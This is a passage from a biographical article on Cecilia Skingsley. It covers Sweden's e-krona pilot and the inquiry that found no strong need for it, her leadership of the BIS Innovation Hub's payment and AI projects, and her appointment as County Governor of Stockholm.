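In its second e-krona report, in October 2018, the Riksbank suggested starting a pilot in 2019 and said a launch would be possible by 2021, according to Meyer (2018). Development with a technical supplier began only in February 2020, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024*. The whole pilot took place in an isolated test environment. The Riksbank's *The e-krona pilot* describes the pilot's four phases.

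In the first phase of the e-krona pilot, the Riksbank and its supplier built a network on Corda, a platform from the company R3 that uses a form of blockchain technology. The e-kronor were tokens, digital units of value that only the Riksbank could create or destroy. Banks and other participants would run their own nodes, the computers that make up the network, and pass tokens on to customers' digital wallets. Anyone can copy a digital file, so the Riksbank ran a "notary node" to check that a token hadn't already been spent. The basic model worked, but the Riksbank said it needed to investigate further whether the technology could handle retail payments on a national scale, PaymentsJournal reported.

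The second phase connected the network to banks' systems and shops' payment terminals, and tested its performance and offline use. In April 2022, the Riksbank judged the integration with banks a success, according to cryptonewz's *Sweden Wants to Test E-Krona Viability for Smart Payments* (2022). Offline payments could work too, but the Riksbank was still looking into privacy.

Later in 2022, staff studied how the Riksbank and private companies might divide the work. They also tested programmable payments, which go through only if preset conditions are met. The Riksbank published the results in April 2023, according to Coinspeaker's *Swedish Central Bank Proposes Collaborative Model for e-Krona Retail Payments* (2023).

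The last phase dealt only with offline payments. These are difficult because a phone with no connection cannot check with the notary node whether someone has already spent a token. In the second phase, the system had copied e-kronor onto a phone. Now the Riksbank tried a card that stored only a balance and a list of transactions. Each offline payment changed the balance on the card, and the central system updated its records once there was a connection. The Riksbank concluded that a secure offline currency was possible with the right limits and regulations, according to cryptonewz's *Sweden's Riksbank Releases Final Report on CBDC Project*.

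The pilot resolved many engineering questions, but a test environment could not show whether Swedes would want e-kronor or how much money they would take out of their banks to get them.

### What Skingsley was responsible for

Skingsley chaired the e-krona project's steering group for its first two years and gave up the chair in November 2018, as she said in her speech that month. Her direct responsibility for the project ended before the pilot began, but as a member of the Executive Board she shared responsibility for what the Riksbank did during the pilot. She left on 15 August 2022, according to the Riksbank's *Cecilia Skingsley to become new Head of the BIS Innovation Hub* (2022). By then the pilot's first two phases were over and the third was under way.

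She also chaired the retail payments council and the cash management advisory board, according to a CfC St. Moritz conference biography from her time as first deputy governor. The council brings together banks, card companies, shops, consumers and public authorities for discussion, normally twice a year, according to the Riksbank's *Dialogue on the market for payment services*. Its working groups study particular problems. In 2018, for example, the council was examining what would happen to card payments if connections failed. Only some cards would still work. A complete breakdown of the internet and telecommunications would also stop cash withdrawals, so cash was a less reliable backup than it seemed.

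She represented the Riksbank on the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which sets standards for payment systems and gives central banks a place to cooperate, according to the BIS's *About the CPMI*. Shortly before moving to Basel, she chaired the committee's working group on the future of payments, according to Point Zero Forum.

### The case against, and the inquiry of 2023

Swedish banks often told the Riksbank that nobody needed an e-krona and that launching one would intrude on the private sector. Skingsley replied in 2018 that the Riksbank had issued banknotes for over a century before private banks did. Her reply answers the charge of intrusion but does not show that an e-krona was needed.

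The critics found better support in an official inquiry. The Riksbank had asked parliament for one in 2019, according to its *Aino Bunge on the final report of the Payments Inquiry*. The government appointed Anna Kinberg Batra to lead it in December 2020, Lepecq (2023) reports in *Sweden*. She presented its report of more than 900 pages on 31 March 2023, according to Central Banking's *Sweden does not yet need CBDC, inquiry finds*.

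*The state and the payments* (2023), the report of Sweden's payments inquiry (Betalningsutredningen), did not find a strong enough need for the Riksbank to issue an e-krona. Private firms already supplied most of the money that Swedes used, and public confidence in it had survived several financial crises. An e-krona might improve competition and preparedness, but the state could pursue the same aims through regulation and supervision. The inquiry favoured two measures that would not draw deposits out of the banks. For emergencies, it proposed that the state guarantee the credit risk when shops accept offline digital payments for food, fuel and medicine. For people without bank accounts, it wanted banks to offer more accounts with limited services instead of turning customers away.

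The argument about excluded groups is especially awkward for the e-krona's supporters. In its 2018 report, the Riksbank pointed to older people and people with disabilities who had trouble with digital payments, but an e-krona is itself a digital payment. A simple card might help some of them. The inquiry preferred to help more people use existing digital payment services and to protect cash for the rest.

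The inquiry also questioned how fast cash was disappearing. People were paying with it less, but demand for it had hardly changed in five years, perhaps because they were keeping some at home for emergencies. The inquiry found no sign that Sweden would become cashless in the foreseeable future. Skingsley's 2018 warning that the country might soon lose functioning cash seems to have been too pessimistic.

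On the evidence of 2023, the critics of issuing an e-krona had the better case. But the inquiry, Betalningsutredningen, also wanted the Riksbank to keep preparing in case parliament changed its mind, and to report back in 2024. Skingsley had asked for something close to this in 2016. The inquiry added that a digital euro might lead Swedes to use the euro more in Sweden, which could make the Riksbank's monetary policy less effective.

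Under the new Riksbank Act, parliament decides whether the Riksbank may issue an e-krona. In 2018, the Riksbank had believed it could issue a simple version on its own authority, but the Act ruled that out.

### Where the e-krona stands in 2026

The pilot ended in autumn 2023 and the Riksbank shut down the platform. By March 2025 the bank's main task in this area was to follow the work on a digital euro, according to its *Payments Report 2025* (2025).

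In October 2026 the Riksbank took the matter back to parliament, arguing in a letter to the Finance Committee that Sweden should start preparing legislation for a possible digital krona, according to *Sweden's central bank puts digital krona back on the agenda* (Pedersen, 2026). The European Central Bank plans to pilot a digital euro in the second half of 2027 and wants to be ready to launch it in 2029. The Riksbank fears that Europe will design its payment systems and laws around the euro, leaving Sweden at a disadvantage. It also wants a way to pay that could survive cyberattacks and the failure of private providers. It is less worried for now about stablecoins, private digital assets that usually track the US dollar.

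Ten years earlier, Skingsley's reasons were mostly about people's access to state money as cash declined, whereas the Riksbank now gives more weight to national security and competition from foreign currencies. Cash use has kept declining, and only 5 per cent of Swedes in a 2026 survey had used cash for their latest purchase, according to Reuters' *Swedish central bank revives e-krona debate as digital euro, stablecoin threat grows* (2026).

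Per Jansson, who voted against Skingsley on bond purchases in 2016 and is still a deputy governor, told Reuters that the Riksbank had not taken a stance on whether to issue an e-krona. He said the legislation and other preparations would take at least five years, so any launch would come in late 2031 or later.

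## Head of the BIS Innovation Hub, 2022–2025, and the move to Stockholm County

The BIS announced on 7 June 2022 that Skingsley would head its Innovation Hub. She was to start on 14 September for a five-year term, with a seat on the bank's Executive Committee (BIS, 2022). She succeeded Benoît Cœuré, who had become president of France's competition authority that January.

The BIS runs the Hub with the central banks that host its centres. Skingsley (2024), in *Change happens*, a speech in Philadelphia, called it a joint venture. The BIS and the host share an office and both supply staff, who typically stay two or three years and work on a particular project. Skingsley already knew the arrangement as a host, because she had helped the Riksbank secure the Stockholm centre, which it shares with the central banks of Denmark, Iceland and Norway. By autumn 2024 the Hub employed almost 100 people.

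The Hub builds prototypes to test whether ideas are technically possible. It does not sell products or run payment systems for the public. Skingsley told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that the Hub could show "what could be done", while legislators and governments decided "what should be done". She also advised other authorities to give a few people a separate IT environment, where they could "blow up things" without affecting a central bank's everyday systems.

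### What she set out to do

In March 2023, six months into the job, Skingsley said on a BIS podcast that central banks had to understand structural changes as well as the ups and downs of the economy. According to Podchaser, her examples were the slow process of globalisation and the sudden shock of the pandemic. She told Barefoot that following economics was no longer enough and that central banks had to experiment with technology to understand it fully.

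The Hub then had about 20 projects under way. Some were tools for central banks, such as Rio, which measures how easily currencies are trading in real time. Others were more ambitious, such as Project Nexus. More than 60 countries or regions had fast payment systems like Sweden's Swish, but these worked only domestically. Nexus was meant to connect them so that people could pay each other instantly across borders. Skingsley thought getting it going would do "a whole lot of good".

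In *Walk the Talk*, a speech at the Bank of England, Skingsley (2023) counted a project as a success if it produced a working prototype or showed that an idea was not worth pursuing. This standard is reasonable for research, but it makes it hard for any project to fail, so the number of completed projects is a poor measure of how useful they were.

By autumn 2024 she had named tokenisation and artificial intelligence as important areas for the Hub. In a January 2025 BIS podcast about the 2025–26 work programme, she looked back on the Hub's first five years and discussed how it could remain useful to central banks.

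### Mariana: exchanging currencies without a dealer

When two banks exchange euros for Swiss francs, they can take up to two days to complete the payments, and one bank might pay and never receive the other currency. Project Mariana tested a way to trade and pay at the same moment. The Hub built it with the Bank of France, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Swiss National Bank, according to the BIS's final report, *Project Mariana* (2023).

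The project used hypothetical wholesale CBDCs in euros, Singapore dollars and Swiss francs. Each central bank issued its currency on its own domestic platform. To trade, a commercial bank moved its money over a "bridge" to a shared international network. The bridge locked the money on the domestic platform and released the same amount on the network. Three relay programs handled transfers in each direction, and two of them had to confirm every transfer, so a hacker who took over only one could not move money.

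On the network, banks traded with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of currencies and sets prices by formula. Other banks supply the currencies and earn fees on the trades.

One simple formula keeps the product of two balances constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 million euros and 1,000 million francs, so the product of the balances in millions is 1,000,000. If a bank pays in 50 million euros, the pool then holds 1,050 million euros. The francs must fall to 952.4 million to keep the product the same, so the bank receives 47.6 million francs.

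| | Euros in pool (million) | Francs in pool (million) | Price of a very small trade (francs per euro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| After | 1,050 | 952.4 | 0.91 |

The bank got about 0.95 francs per euro, almost 5 per cent less than the price before it traded. This loss is called slippage. Euros are now cheaper in the pool than elsewhere, so other traders can profit by buying them there until the pool's price matches the market. If the market price itself changes, those traders profit at the expense of the banks that filled the pool, and the fees have to cover the banks' loss.

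No bank would accept a cost of 5 per cent for a routine currency trade, so Mariana used a more complex formula that kept prices steadier around the current rate, and put all three currencies in one pool. In simulations, a trade of 50 million between euros and francs cost 0.01 per cent if the pool held about €1.8 billion. To match that cost with the simple formula above, ignoring fees, the pool would have needed about €500 billion in euros alone.

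The prototype worked, and Skingsley said it had shown that it was "feasible to exchange wholesale CBDC across borders" in this way, as quoted in The Full FX's *BIS Envisages DeFi FX Spot Market After Mariana "Success"*.

It did not show that banks would want to do so. They would have to put money in the pool in advance, whereas today they can offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference later. The pool would also have to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the trades to keep their cost the same. The BIS left open whether trading this way could compete with existing markets. It did not test privacy, technical performance or links to existing payment systems, or assess the security of the bridges in detail. The bridges had been complicated to build even though every platform used a version of Ethereum, a widely used blockchain.

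### Agorá: keeping the banks in the middle

Skingsley presented Project Agorá in April 2024 with Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's head of research. The project involved the central banks of England, France (for the euro area), Japan, Korea, Mexico and Switzerland, along with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. More than 40 private financial firms took part through the Institute of International Finance, an industry association.

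The project deals with large payments between countries. These usually pass through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for one another. Agustín Carstens, then the BIS's general manager, blamed delays in these payments on old systems that exchange long sequences of messages and on checks that staff often make by hand (Finneseth, 2024, *BIS withdraws from Project mBridge after BRICS lauded its potential*).

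Agorá put tokenised bank deposits and tokenised central bank money on one shared platform. In outline, when a Mexican company pays a Japanese supplier, the company's bank reduces its peso deposit, the banks exchange pesos for yen and settle with each other in central bank money, and the supplier's bank adds yen to the supplier's deposit. The software carries out either all of these steps or none, which is called atomic settlement, so no bank can pay without being paid.

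The companies in this example hold commercial bank money throughout, so Agorá avoids the main difficulty with an e-krona, which is that it could draw deposits out of the banks. This is probably one reason so many banks were willing to join.

The results came out on 27 May 2026, almost a year after Skingsley had left. According to the BIS's *Project Agorá shows how tokenisation can improve wholesale cross-border payments* (2026), the prototype achieved atomic settlement across currencies while each central bank kept control of its own money. Lawyers also concluded that payments could become final (irreversible) under the laws of all seven jurisdictions. The participants still have to work out technical and contractual requirements that fit each country's law.

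This favourable account comes from the organisers, and the prototype had not yet moved real money. They plan to test real payments in some currencies, and the Bank of Canada has joined. Those tests should show more clearly whether the platform saves enough time and money to justify replacing systems that already work.

### mBridge and the BIS's withdrawal

Of these three projects, mBridge came closest to everyday use and caused the BIS the most political trouble. The Hub started it in 2021, before Skingsley arrived, with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024.

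The partners built a shared ledger that let commercial banks pay each other across borders in several central banks' digital currencies. Each of the four founding central banks ran a computer that checked transactions. The partners tested the ledger with real money in 2022. According to the BIS, it became a "minimum viable product" in mid-2024, meaning a basic version that could handle real payments where a country was ready for them.

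Dollar payments usually go through banks that the US authorities can order to block them, so a platform that needs no dollars makes such orders less effective. mBridge was a major topic when the BRICS countries, which include Russia and China, met in Kazan in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024) reports that the BIS left the project after President Vladimir Putin identified the underlying technology as a way around sanctions.

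Carstens announced the withdrawal at a banking conference in Madrid on 31 October. He said the BIS was leaving because it had been involved for four years and the partners could carry on by themselves, not because of failure or politics. According to Graham's report for Reuters, he also said that mBridge was not "the BRICS bridge" and that the BIS did not work with countries under sanctions.

His explanation fits the Hub's practice of building something and leaving others to decide what to do with it. But he said in the same answer that mBridge was "not mature enough to start operating" and would need many more years, so it was an odd time to declare the job done. The BIS also had an obvious reason to distance itself from a platform that Putin was promoting. Politics seems likely to have affected at least the timing, though nothing the BIS has published confirms this.

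Carstens spoke for the BIS on the decision, and it is unclear how far Skingsley supported it. At an event in Philadelphia eight days earlier, she had described the Hub's work without mentioning mBridge. She told the audience that the organisers had kept asking what she wanted to announce, and that she had to disappoint them.

The partners carried on, and much faster than Carstens had suggested. By January 2026 mBridge had processed more than 4,000 payments worth $55.5 billion, according to Atlantic Council figures in ARY News' *mBridge*. Kim (2026), in *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, reported a higher figure from an official at China's central bank, who also said that 49 commercial banks had joined. Both accounts put the digital yuan's share at about 95 per cent.

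### Artificial intelligence at the Hub

By June 2024, the BIS had eight projects involving AI (Jones, 2024, *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says*). Project Aurora looked for money laundering. Criminals can spread payments over several banks and countries, so that each bank sees only a fragment of the pattern. Aurora combined machine learning with methods that protect private data to look for these patterns across firms and borders. In September, Skingsley (2024) said in *The transformative power of innovation in the financial system* that this could substantially improve the detection of complex schemes, though she gave no figures.

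Project Gaia used AI to extract climate data from company reports, which are hard to compare because firms present the data in different ways. The Hub's Swiss centre also worked with the Swiss National Bank on Project Neo, which explored AI for monetary policy. In Central Banking's *Cecilia Skingsley on monetary policy tech and a unified ledger*, Skingsley said the Hub took up this area after many requests from central banks, mainly for help with forecasting.

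In June 2024 she pointed out that the new AI models were untested and could "hallucinate", or make things up. She told Reuters that she could not see a future in which an AI set interest rates, saying, "We like to hold humans accountable." Her concern about reliability may weaken as models improve, but even if an AI forecast inflation better than any board, voters and parliament would still need someone to answer for the decision.

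In her September speech, she also said that banks might come to depend on a few suppliers of algorithms, that criminals could use AI for more sophisticated fraud and cyberattacks, and that biased systems could treat people unfairly. She said that she was drawing on the BIS's annual economic report, so the speech is weaker evidence of her personal views than the remark about interest rates. The BIS had warned in June that AI could worsen herding, bank runs and fire sales. It also called for central banks to share data and AI tools, and Skingsley repeated that call.

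On 7 May 2024 Skingsley held a public conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari at the BIS Innovation Summit. Harari said that AI might make finance too complicated for any human to understand, and that this would be "the end of democracy" because voters could no longer hold anyone responsible. He proposed building good institutions as a remedy. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) quotes only Harari from the conversation. Skingsley's comment on interest rates seven weeks later shows a similar concern with accountability, but she did not predict anything so drastic.

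### How much the Hub achieved

When Skingsley left, Carstens credited her with completing the Hub's expansion to seven centres and concluding over 30 projects. Five of those centres were already open when the BIS appointed her, and it already expected to open the other two later in 2022, one in Toronto and one shared between Frankfurt and Paris. The Toronto centre did not open until 2024.

The number of projects is less certain. Skingsley spoke of "more than 40 projects under our belt" in September 2024 and "more than 30 projects to date" in October. The higher number may include unfinished work. Some of the projects began before she took over.

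Much of the Hub's output was knowledge, such as the finding that currency pools need a lot of money, and its value to central banks is hard to measure. Seven central banks and dozens of firms chose to continue with Agorá after seeing the prototype, which is better evidence of value than the tally. But a critic could reasonably point out that the BIS left the only one of the three large payment projects that carries substantial sums.

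Skingsley said in 2023 that the more successful the Hub was, the more pushback it would get from those who did not want change. Some banks and card companies may resist for that reason, but people can also oppose a CBDC because they worry about privacy or doubt that it is needed. In 2024 she acknowledged that privacy, choice and geopolitics raised difficult questions, but argued that central banks had a duty to investigate them.

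### Leaving Basel early

On 22 May 2025 the Swedish government named Skingsley County Governor of Stockholm from 15 June. She left Basel more than two years before her term there was due to end in September 2027.

In *BIS Innovation Hub Head Exits Early*, an article for the currency-market publication The Full FX, Lambert (2025) predicted that speculation would grow about the BIS's commitment to CBDCs, citing its withdrawal from mBridge and the US administration's rejection of CBDCs. Lambert gave no evidence that Skingsley left because of a disagreement over the BIS's plans, and the offer of a senior post in her home city is enough to explain her departure.

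Later events do not suggest that the BIS was abandoning the field. Agorá continued, and the Hub's new head, Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli, came from a job dealing with payments and currencies. He had been an assistant director at the International Monetary Fund, where he chaired its coordination group on digital money, according to BIS (2025). On 1 March 2026 he began a five-year term, taking over from Andréa Maechler, the BIS's deputy general manager, who had been running the Hub. But Agorá involves money for financial institutions, so its survival is weak evidence of BIS enthusiasm for digital cash for the public.

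### County Governor of Stockholm

Skingsley now leads the county administrative board, which coordinates the county's development in line with national goals. The board is separate from the county council, which residents elect. The government appoints governors for six years, according to Wikipedia's *County administrative boards of Sweden*, so her term would normally last until 2031.

Skingsley heads the county administrative board, Länsstyrelsen Stockholm. Its organisation chart (Länsstyrelsen Stockholm, 2026) includes units for animal welfare, farming, nature conservation, wildlife and the supervision of municipalities and foundations, as well as an office for civil defence. Her predecessor was Anna Kinberg Batra, with an acting governor in between, according to Wikipedia's article on Skingsley. Kinberg Batra had led the inquiry that found no strong need for the e-krona.

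The board also analyses the local economy, which is closer to Skingsley's earlier career than the rest of its work. In March 2026 the board (Länsstyrelsen Stockholm) published *Gradvis konjunkturförstärkning, men avvaktande arbetsmarknad* ("Gradual economic recovery, but a hesitant labour market"). Sweden's economy had grown by about 1.5 per cent in 2025, after three weak years. In Stockholm County, total wages were rising, companies' sales had begun to recover and more people were starting businesses. Skingsley put her own name to forecasts at Swedbank and the Riksbank, but she does not do so at the board.
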